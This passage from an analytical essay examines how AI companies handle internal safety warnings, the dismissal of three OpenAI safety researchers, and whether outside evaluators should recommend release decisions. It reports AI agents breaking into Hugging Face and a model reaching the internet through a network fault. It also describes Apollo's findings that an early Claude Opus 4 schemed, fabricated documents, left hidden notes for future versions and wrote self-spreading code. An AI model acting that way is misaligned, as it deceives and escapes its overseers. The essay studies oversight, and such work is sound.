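2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report. It decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing.
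3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards and the group judges them. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

At the fourth step, the adviser reports to the person whose launch is at stake, since the group's members work for the leadership they advise. Under the framework, members are also supposed to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Proportionate advice is easier to follow, but this instruction burdens only the members who want to stop a launch. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's chair changes every year, which limits both attachment and experience.

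One executive may also be responsible for both research and safety. In August 2026 Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for both, said that teams whose training runs fell short of new safety requirements would wait as long as it took to meet them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive in charge of both can stop work quickly, but she has to weigh one against the other herself when they conflict.

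According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave the board a veto over these decisions. The board committee's present powers rest on agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company under a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says that the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can halt a release. But its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. All of the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, also sit on the company's board.

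Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed. To proceed without stronger safeguards, they first had to present their reasons and evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and appoint some of the directors. The trust could not veto the decision. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so Anthropic too had one person responsible for both developing models and overseeing their safety. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval to internal councils, including one on the safety of highly capable AI.

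Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose job was managing risk. Most frameworks left unclear who had the final say or a veto, so a tester relying on them might not know whom to persuade. The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

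### Warnings that stopped work

Some internal warnings have delayed launches. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that his committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. The public learned this only because of the trial, and Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee intervened.

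The larger pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August the company paused internal work on its Astra model until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. That run restarted on 28 August. On 20 September another model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

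At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, an AFP report, says the company found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. This is the clearest case of an internal finding overriding a launch date. It shows less about the safety team's influence than it seems to, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions either, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to cancel. OpenAI also had other models to sell. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price and had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by mid-November. AFP attributes the decision to the company as a whole, so it is unclear whether testers had to overcome any resistance.

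Earlier warnings, which would have been much easier to act on, had failed. Not For Private Gain's chronology, drawn from published accounts, begins in May, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

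OpenAI's five steps suit strategic warnings better than tactical ones like these. The steps begin with planned tests of what a model can do and end with a decision about releasing it. The responders in June had to decide on the spot whether odd behaviour justified stopping an experiment. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this would have helped in June only if someone had given the order.

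### Warnings that staff say went nowhere

In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he led the "superalignment" team for controlling future systems smarter than people. According to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024), he thought the company cared more about new products than about making them safe. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. William Saunders, a former member of the team, gave a similar reason for quitting, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Five former OpenAI researchers then signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence staff. Several current employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

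OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, who oversaw testing for catastrophic risks, to other work in 2024. His successors also left the role, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that it had no permanent holder. In summer 2026 OpenAI split up the preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the team was the third safety structure the company had dissolved, but the timing does not prove a link to the Hugging Face attack.

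Spreading testers around a company can make them more useful because they learn sooner what engineers are building. But their new managers may have their own launches to deliver. For a similar reason, Kent opposed the State Department's plan to break up his unit.

In September 2026 David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. OpenAI says it is expanding its work with independent evaluators and strengthening its monitoring during training, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

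Coxon's resignation may have achieved more than any internal memo. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development, but the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing" only in September, after Coxon's warning had spread widely. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack also came out between the letter and the endorsements, so he does not deserve all the credit. Still, the sequence suggests that executives responded more to public alarm than to their own staff, which is a problem because employees who have to resign to be heard can do so only once.

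Departures are weak evidence of how often companies ignore warnings. People whose warnings are heeded seldom resign over them, and companies rarely announce that a tester persuaded them to drop a plan. Many complaints also stay unknown because the people who made them still work at the company.

### When the company changes the rule

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Without such a lead, a safety team finding that would have required a pause under the old policy would no longer require one.

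The action threshold shows why a company might want this. Suppose that a pause costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If pausing would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile once the probability passes 0.2 percent. If a rival would release a similar model within weeks, the pause might remove only a tenth of the risk, which would raise the threshold to 2 percent. A warning of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would therefore justify pausing for a company with a long lead but not for one in a close race. This reasoning is sound for one company acting alone.

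This reasoning works badly when every company uses it. Each one keeps going because the others would, so a risk they could have avoided together remains. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. Anthropic also judges the length of its own lead, at a time when it would rather not stop.

OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival, which gives outsiders some conditions to check.

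Executives have a strong reason to pressure testers whose findings would automatically stop a multibillion-dollar project. They have less reason to do so if they can accept an unwelcome finding and proceed anyway. Anthropic's looser rule could therefore make findings less likely to be politicized but more likely to have no effect on decisions. It at least puts responsibility for proceeding on the people who decide.

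OpenAI did not formally change its rule for the most dangerous models, but it decided which safeguards would be sufficient only after it knew which model had to pass. Its framework requires it to halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level in cybersecurity, and the company began releasing it that month. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI had, however, responded to the warning by pausing work and tightening its security.

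### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators.

Their dispute with the company began over the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, which lets staff see what a model is planning. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve it. By August 2026 Balesni and colleagues were proposing that companies agree not to build models that hide it. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and that he gave Greenblatt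 a version without company secrets.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI started a leak investigation. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

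| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information | a pretext to punish outspokenness about safety or work with outside evaluators |
| Contact with outsiders | the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | talking to METR was Korbak's job, and board members and executives knew about the contacts |
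| Signal | not an approved channel, but not the only reason | disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in the industry |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | the access itself was not the problem | she had asked the company to remove it, opened one email by mistake and reported it |
| Explanation given | the company keeps individual employment matters private | nothing in writing about what they had mishandled |

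OpenAI's research leaders also said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not say what the breach was, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes.

Outsiders cannot establish what information the three mishandled, or whether they shared any of it. The deleted messages might have shown whether they were at fault. It is suspicious that OpenAI dismissed three of its most prominent safety advocates at once. But their advocacy involved unusually frequent contact with outsiders, which gave them more chances to break a confidentiality rule and gave the company more reason to look for violations. Both accounts would be partly right if the three broke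 a rule that OpenAI enforces strictly only against people it finds troublesome.

A fair test would compare this case with how OpenAI treats other employees who use Signal with disappearing messages, but the company's records of this are not public. The board's safety committee, to which the three addressed their letter, could read the investigation file and say whether it agrees with the decision.

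The firings affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak and Balesni say former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Formosa Deportiva (2026), which reposts a CNBC story, quotes Balesni as saying that some worry about searches of their personal phones. This is second-hand testimony from interested parties, but it is plausible. An employee who doesn't know which act got a colleague fired will avoid any act that might have. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said they "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, including open discussion with outside safety groups.

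### Protection for the next person

Anonymous reporting is the most common protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and to the board if the report was about the officer. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and promises to investigate them. Anonymity works well when hundreds of people could have made the complaint, but a warning about one training run may come from one of five people who saw the data, and the content will usually identify them.

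A direct line to the board bypasses the executives, but board members are part-time and mostly know what executives tell them. Going to the board has also not always protected employees. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. He says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member weeks before his dismissal. Neither case proves retaliation, but an employee deciding whether to write to a director will know about both. The board committee would be a better channel if it had its own staff, who could take a report, obtain the data and ask executives to explain any later dismissal.

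California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of advanced AI from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That rule is important in disputes like OpenAI's because the employer holds the records.

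The Act protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who happens to find a problem may not qualify. The Act also penalises companies for violating their own published frameworks, so what counts as a breach depends partly on what a company chooses to promise. OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with the Act in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain lists the promise to halt development at the critical level among the commitments missing from the new framework. An employee who reported that OpenAI had broken that promise might have to show a catastrophic danger, which is much harder than showing that the company had violated its framework.

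The Act also protects reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to METR or journalists. Contact with evaluators therefore depends on each company's rules, and OpenAI's are narrow. Under its November agreement with Apollo Research, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards for such work yet.

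The rule makes leaks less likely, but it also keeps employees from using the channel when their concern is about the people they would have to tell. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A useful written policy would name the approved channels, list the secrets that employees may never share, and let employees report a safety concern to an embedded evaluator without first telling their managers.

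## Should AI evaluators recommend decisions or only report findings?

An embedded evaluator who confirms an employee's safety concern has to decide how much to tell the company. She could report only her finding that the monitoring system missed a third of the violations she planted. She could also recommend that the company stop running its agents until it has repaired the monitor. Kent wanted intelligence analysts to compare courses of action "without indicating choice". AI evaluators disagree about whether to follow him. The evaluators who made the best-known recommendation so far, against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were unsure afterward that they had been right.

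### The case for reporting only

Kalkar and colleagues call an evaluator's findings "evidence, not verdicts". They would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what the findings mean for releasing or using a model, because these groups face different decisions. For example, an error rate that should stop an employer from screening job applicants with a model may hardly matter when people use the same model to draft emails, so a general recommendation would be wrong for some users.

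They also want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks justify government action. Few people are qualified to test advanced models, and many of them know one another and the companies' staff. If they decided which models were fit for release, a small, unelected group would in effect be setting policy. Kent's worry about advocacy also applies, since an evaluator who has advised against a release may come to hope that the model proves dangerous.

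The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Kalkar and colleagues' evaluators would check whether a product meets requirements written by someone else, and telling a company that its product has failed is close to a verdict. For each serious fault, they would also describe the evidence needed to show that the company had fixed it, which would make the company's next step fairly clear. They would not say whether the company should sell the product.

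Government institutes also distinguish between reporting results and judging safety. When the British and American institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, they warned readers not to take the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release. AISI says its testing does not aim to declare any system safe. The tests cover only some dangers, and a company could advertise a government's approval to customers who would never read the caveats. A less admirable reason for caution is that an institute that needs a company's consent risks more by opposing a launch than by publishing a success rate.

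AISI does advise other people. After testing Mythos Preview, it gave advice on cyber defence, which did not require it to choose between competing interests because almost everyone wants to avoid being hacked.

International scientific panels avoid recommendations mainly because they serve governments that disagree. American and Chinese officials could both accept a finding about how often safeguards fail, even if neither would sign a call to pause AI development. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 governments, reviews the evidence on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards but does not recommend specific policies. When the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, it asked for an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

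Both panels resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose history shows that politics can affect findings too. Governments approve its summaries line by line, and in 2014 they deleted charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts contained no recommendations, but some governments feared that negotiators would use them to decide which countries should cut emissions most.

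People on a panel that makes no recommendations can advocate policies as individuals. Yoshua Bengio has personally signed calls to pause or prohibit some kinds of AI development, while the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, takes no position. Readers who dislike his campaigning may still discount the report.

### The case for recommending

An evaluator who has read thousands of transcripts of a model's behaviour usually understands them better than an executive does. If she reports only failure rates, the executive has to work out what they imply, perhaps in an afternoon, with a launch at stake. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to contain recommendations as well as conclusions and reasoning, and want boards and executives to receive the full version. Doctors similarly tell patients which treatment they would choose and let the patients decide.

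Advocates of recommendations also fear that people will mistake an evaluator's silence for approval. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model, and many readers will assume that the experts were satisfied. According to *Scheming research*, where Apollo Research lists its assessments, the organisation declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the model recognised tests too often for Apollo to get meaningful results, and complains that Anthropic buried this as a procedural footnote.

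Anthropic released the model anyway. It had its own tests, so the decision may have been reasonable, but the lack of an outside assessment had no visible effect on the launch. Advice to wait until someone could run a meaningful test would have been harder to ignore. Kalkar and colleagues propose a remedy short of advice, in which evaluators would list what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess, and would treat "insufficient evidence" as a proper result.

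A carefully worded finding can also sound like clearance. In July 2026 Apollo reported that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. A customer could easily conclude that the new model needs no extra caution. But if each of five successive models is 20 percent riskier than the one before, no single increase looks substantial, and the fifth model is about 2.5 times as risky as the one that came before the first.

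A recommendation not to release a model makes a far more damaging headline than a failure rate. By Rovner's reasoning, a company therefore has more reason to pressure an evaluator who might make that recommendation, or to deny that evaluator access.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of the model for sabotage and deception. Apollo put the model in staged situations where deceiving its developers would help it reach a goal. According to Apollo's summary, reproduced in Anthropic's system card, this early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for later versions of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

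Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe by scheming. But it considered the rates of deception so high that it advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic printed this advice and said that its own staff had seen largely the same behaviour. It blamed most of this behaviour on the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, the instructions that govern a model's behaviour in a conversation. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only set of fine-tuning examples that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and it changed the training in several ways. It thought that artificial details, such as a company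 called "SocialMedia Co.", made the real level of risk uncertain, but it called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

Anthropic then released the final model without results from Apollo's tests. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum page *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such advice and then did not hire it again for the final version. The contributor also thought companies that admitted no risks at all were far worse.

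Apollo tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison four weeks after the launch. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reports results on seven tasks. When the prompt gave the model a goal without emphasizing it, or gave no goal, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop. It still schemed more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt said that nothing mattered except the goal, the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

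These results only partly support Anthropic. If obedience to prompts had caused most of the trouble, one might expect the biggest improvement where the prompts were most forceful, but Apollo found the opposite. However, one of Apollo's sample prompts told the model to advance renewable energy at the expense of everything else. That instruction is not obviously harmful, so training the model to resist harmful instructions may not have changed its response.

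Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that later tests found behaviour similar to Opus 4's in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That makes Anthropic's comparison with other models on the market more plausible, though it does not show that any of them is safe.

Apollo remained unsure whether its recommendation had been adequate or overly cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, which of the company's safety levels applied or what safeguards the released version would have. It also could not tell how well behaviour in its tests would predict behaviour in real use. Apollo called its advice a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training first, and said that people had sometimes misunderstood it. Fortune (2025) did make clear that the advice concerned an early version.

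Apollo also published the wording it would have preferred. In that version, it predicted that everyday users would probably experience some deception, and recommended finding the source of the behaviour and doing more safety training before any deployment. This advice is better because it specifies the work to do and includes a prediction that Anthropic could check against its own usage records. Anthropic broadly did this work, so it did not overrule Apollo as flatly as the original sentence suggests. The weakest part of Anthropic's conduct was releasing the final model without an outside retest, which might have caused only a short delay.

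The episode is some evidence against the fear that evaluators become attached to their advice. Apollo published results showing that the released model had improved, and publicly doubted its own recommendation. But Anthropic was a client, so Apollo had a commercial reason to be gracious.

### What a recommendation assumes

Apollo's tests could not show whether Anthropic should wait, because the answer also depends on the losses from a delay and the seriousness of the harm. Suppose a delay would cause a loss of 50, in any unit, and would entirely prevent a harm. A regulator who puts the harm at 1,000 would then favor delay if the harm were more than 5 percent likely, while an executive who puts it at 200 would favor delay only if it were more than 25 percent likely.

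Suppose an evaluator reports a 10 percent probability. The regulator, who expects a release to cost 100, prefers to delay, while the executive, who expects it to cost 20, prefers to release. Both accept the finding, and neither has reasoned badly. An evaluator who writes "do not release" has adopted the regulator's threshold. Decision-makers can apply their own thresholds to an estimate, as Elazar did when he put Israel's army on alert in the spring of 1973 despite Zeira's calm assessment.

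The evaluator can instead state the break-even point. If the probability of harm is 10 percent, a delay is worthwhile for anyone who considers the harm more than ten times as bad as the delay. If the evidence only puts the probability between 3 and 20 percent, a delay is worthwhile for anyone who considers the harm more than about 33 times as bad, and not for anyone who considers it less than 5 times as bad. The executive, who considers it 4 times as bad, would release anywhere in that range. The regulator, who considers it 20 times as bad, would need better evidence to decide.

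The two valuations may differ because the executive's 200 is what the company would lose in lawsuits and customers, while the other 800 would fall on people outside it. Leaving the choice to the decision-maker makes sense when he answers to everyone who might suffer, as an elected minister more or less does. An AI company's chief executive does not answer to all of them, so a rule of reporting only to the company lets the party with the least to lose set the threshold. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating who would bear the harm, which is a finding rather than a recommendation.

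Evaluators seldom know the probability that a model will cause harm. They can measure how often it deceives in staged tests, but estimating harm from that rate takes several guesses. For example, a model might deceive in 30 percent of staged runs. If 1 real session in 10,000 offers a similar opportunity to deceive, 100 million sessions would produce 3,000 attempts. If 1 attempt in 100 does damage, that makes 30 damaging incidents. If each of these two guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the number of incidents could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3,000.

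The company has the usage records that would narrow the range. Apollo adds that its tests do not separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, and that it finds it hard to make clear real-world recommendations from them.

### Whether scientists can avoid value judgments

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave value judgments to others. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

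AI evaluators face Rudner's problem whenever they say that a model passed or failed. For instance, a company might promise to delay a model that misbehaves in more than 5 percent of runs, and evaluators might fail any model that misbehaves in more than 5 of 100 test runs. A model with a true rate of 4 percent would then fail about 21 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 7 percent would pass about 29 percent of the time. If evaluators instead failed models after 3 bad runs, they would miss fewer dangerous models but delay more harmless ones. To choose between these thresholds, they have to judge which mistake is worse, and they can't settle that with statistics.

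The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state a probability and let each user decide. For example, people might give the same batch of polio vaccine to children or to animals, and the two uses would require different degrees of certainty. Kalkar and colleagues take a similar position.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey could answer that being 10 percent confident of something is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. That seems right for a forecaster who gives his own odds, but it is less convincing for an institution, which has to decide when its estimate is good enough to publish.

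Value judgments also affect findings before anyone writes a conclusion. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed studies of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. How a pathologist should classify a borderline slide depends partly on whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to report one that isn't there. AI evaluators also see borderline cases, where a transcript could show either a scheming model or a confused one, and the rate of scheming they report depends on how they count those cases.

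Jeffrey's advice therefore removes the most obvious value judgment but leaves others. Evaluators could publish two rates, one that counts the doubtful transcripts as scheming and one that doesn't. If a reader would make the same decision with either rate, the dispute over those transcripts doesn't matter for that decision.

### Designs between reporting and recommending

Several arrangements give decision-makers more than a bare finding without letting evaluators decide. Each protects a different kind of distance between them.

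| Design | Who weighs harm against cost | Distance it protects | Distance it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options without a choice | the decision-maker, after the tests | advice | knowledge of plans, since the evaluator must learn what the company could do |
| Limits agreed in advance | the decision-maker, before the tests | advice, and to some extent pay and career | knowledge of plans, since the evaluator must know which decision the test informs |
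| Recommendations that need a public answer | the evaluator proposes and the decision-maker replies | publication | advice |
| Escalation | a board or government, if executives do not act | place in the organisation, since the evaluator can go over an executive's head | some advice, since the evaluator judges what is serious |

#### Options without a choice

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke compares an expert to someone helping a visitor find dinner. An advocate recommends one restaurant. An honest broker describes the restaurants within reach and lets the visitor pick. Pielke also warns against "stealth" advocates, who claim to present only science while steering people towards the policy they prefer. He thinks information is enough to settle a decision when people share a goal, as when a tornado is approaching their building, but not when they disagree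 about values, as they do over abortion. A decision about releasing an AI model falls between the two, since nobody at the company wants a catastrophe but people disagree about how much to give up to avoid one.

More options can make that disagreement matter less. Suppose the company in the earlier example could also spend 8 on extra training that cuts the probability of harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. The figures below are expected total costs.

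| Option | Regulator (harm 1,000) | Executive (harm 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 20 |
| Delay until the harm is impossible | 50 | 50 |
| Train further, then release | 28 | 12 |

Both now prefer the extra training, although they still disagree about how bad the harm would be. A recommendation against release would have started an unnecessary argument. Claude Opus 4 was probably a case like this.

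An outsider may not know the third option exists. Anthropic's own engineers discovered the missing training data, and Apollo could not have listed restoring it as an option. Pielke thinks a group of experts with different backgrounds usually makes a better broker than one person. For AI, the group would have to include someone who knows how the company trains its models, which is an argument for working inside the company.

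#### Limits agreed in advance

A company can also decide how it will respond to a result before seeing it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, proposes that evaluators explain which decisions a test informs and which outcomes would lead the company to ship, fix, redesign or more closely monitor a model. They could put this in the report or in a plan registered beforehand.

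Apollo and Anthropic might have agreed, for example, that if the snapshot schemed more than Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic would train it further and have Apollo retest it before release. Apollo could then have triggered a retest by reporting a number, without giving any view on the launch. Such an agreement also gives the evaluator some protection from retaliation, because a company would find it awkward to punish someone for applying the company's own rule.

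A fixed limit may only move the pressure, though. If 5 bad runs stop a launch and 4 do not, executives will care a lot about whether the fifth transcript really shows scheming. Whoever sets the limit can also set it very high. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The risk would have to be one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

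The word "imminent" effectively limits the bill to tactical warnings. An evaluator who found that models were steadily getting better at helping people make weapons would have an important strategic warning, but it would not trigger the bill. Companies can also rewrite limits they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A limit is more useful if someone else has to agree to any change.

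#### Recommendations that need a public answer

Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators recommend freely and requiring the developer to reply. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and when, explain why it declined the others, and later report on its progress. The evaluator's report would list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board has long worked under a version of this arrangement. It investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. When it sends the secretary of transportation a recommendation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board urged the Federal Aviation Administration for years to require child seats for infants on aircraft. The agency refused in 2005 because it estimated that the extra fares would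 lead some families to drive, and that more people would die on the roads.

The board disputed that reasoning, but the public could at least see what the disagreement was about. The investigators understood crashes, while the regulator also had to consider families who would choose not to fly. An AI company might similarly reply that customers would switch to a less safe rival. It would then have to say which rival and why, and others could check the claim.

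This looks like the best arrangement when a company decides and outsiders bear much of the harm. The company keeps the decision but has to reveal something about the threshold it used. Anthropic's system card did part of this by publishing Apollo's advice and explaining what had changed. A fuller reply would have said whether Anthropic intended to ask for a retest and, if not, why.

Companies may respond with vague promises, so somebody has to read the replies and follow up. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes on the record and send technical ones to a panel of other evaluators. This works only if evaluators can publish their recommendations, which depends on the terms they negotiate with each company.

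#### Escalation

An evaluator may have found something too urgent or too secret for a public exchange. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of escalation:

1. The evaluator tells the staff involved, with no agreed next step.
2. A named senior employee responsible for safety must review the findings and oversee the response.
3. The evaluator can take a serious or unresolved concern to the board or another oversight body.
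4. In exceptional cases, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to the government.

METR's visit to Anthropic in March 2026 appears to have used the lowest level, an informal arrangement. METR found a bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no procedure for handling a refusal. Informal arrangements are the easiest to accept and work well when the company agrees with the evaluator, but evaluators need more help when it disagrees.

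A named employee makes it harder for a concern to stay with the team that caused it. But that employee still works for the executives, may want to play down bad news and may lack the authority to delay a launch. An independent board has that authority, but someone has to tell it about the concern. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, required executives to share evidence, including any external feedback, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That feedback would presumably have included Apollo's advice.

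An evaluator can take a finding to the board without recommending anything and leave the response to the directors. She must still judge that the matter is serious enough, which is Rudner's problem again, and Charnock and colleagues leave open what the criteria should be. If she visits only occasionally, she may not discover until her next visit that the company ignored her.

The government level is the hardest to establish as long as companies can refuse to admit evaluators. Charnock and colleagues would reserve it for cases such as imminent threats to safety or possible violations of the law. Who sees a report also depends on which government receives it. AISI's leaders can get a letter to the prime minister, but a report to the American testing center might reach nobody else.

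Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation by their own organisations as well as by the developer. An evaluation firm that hopes the developer will invite it back has a reason to want its employees to keep quiet.
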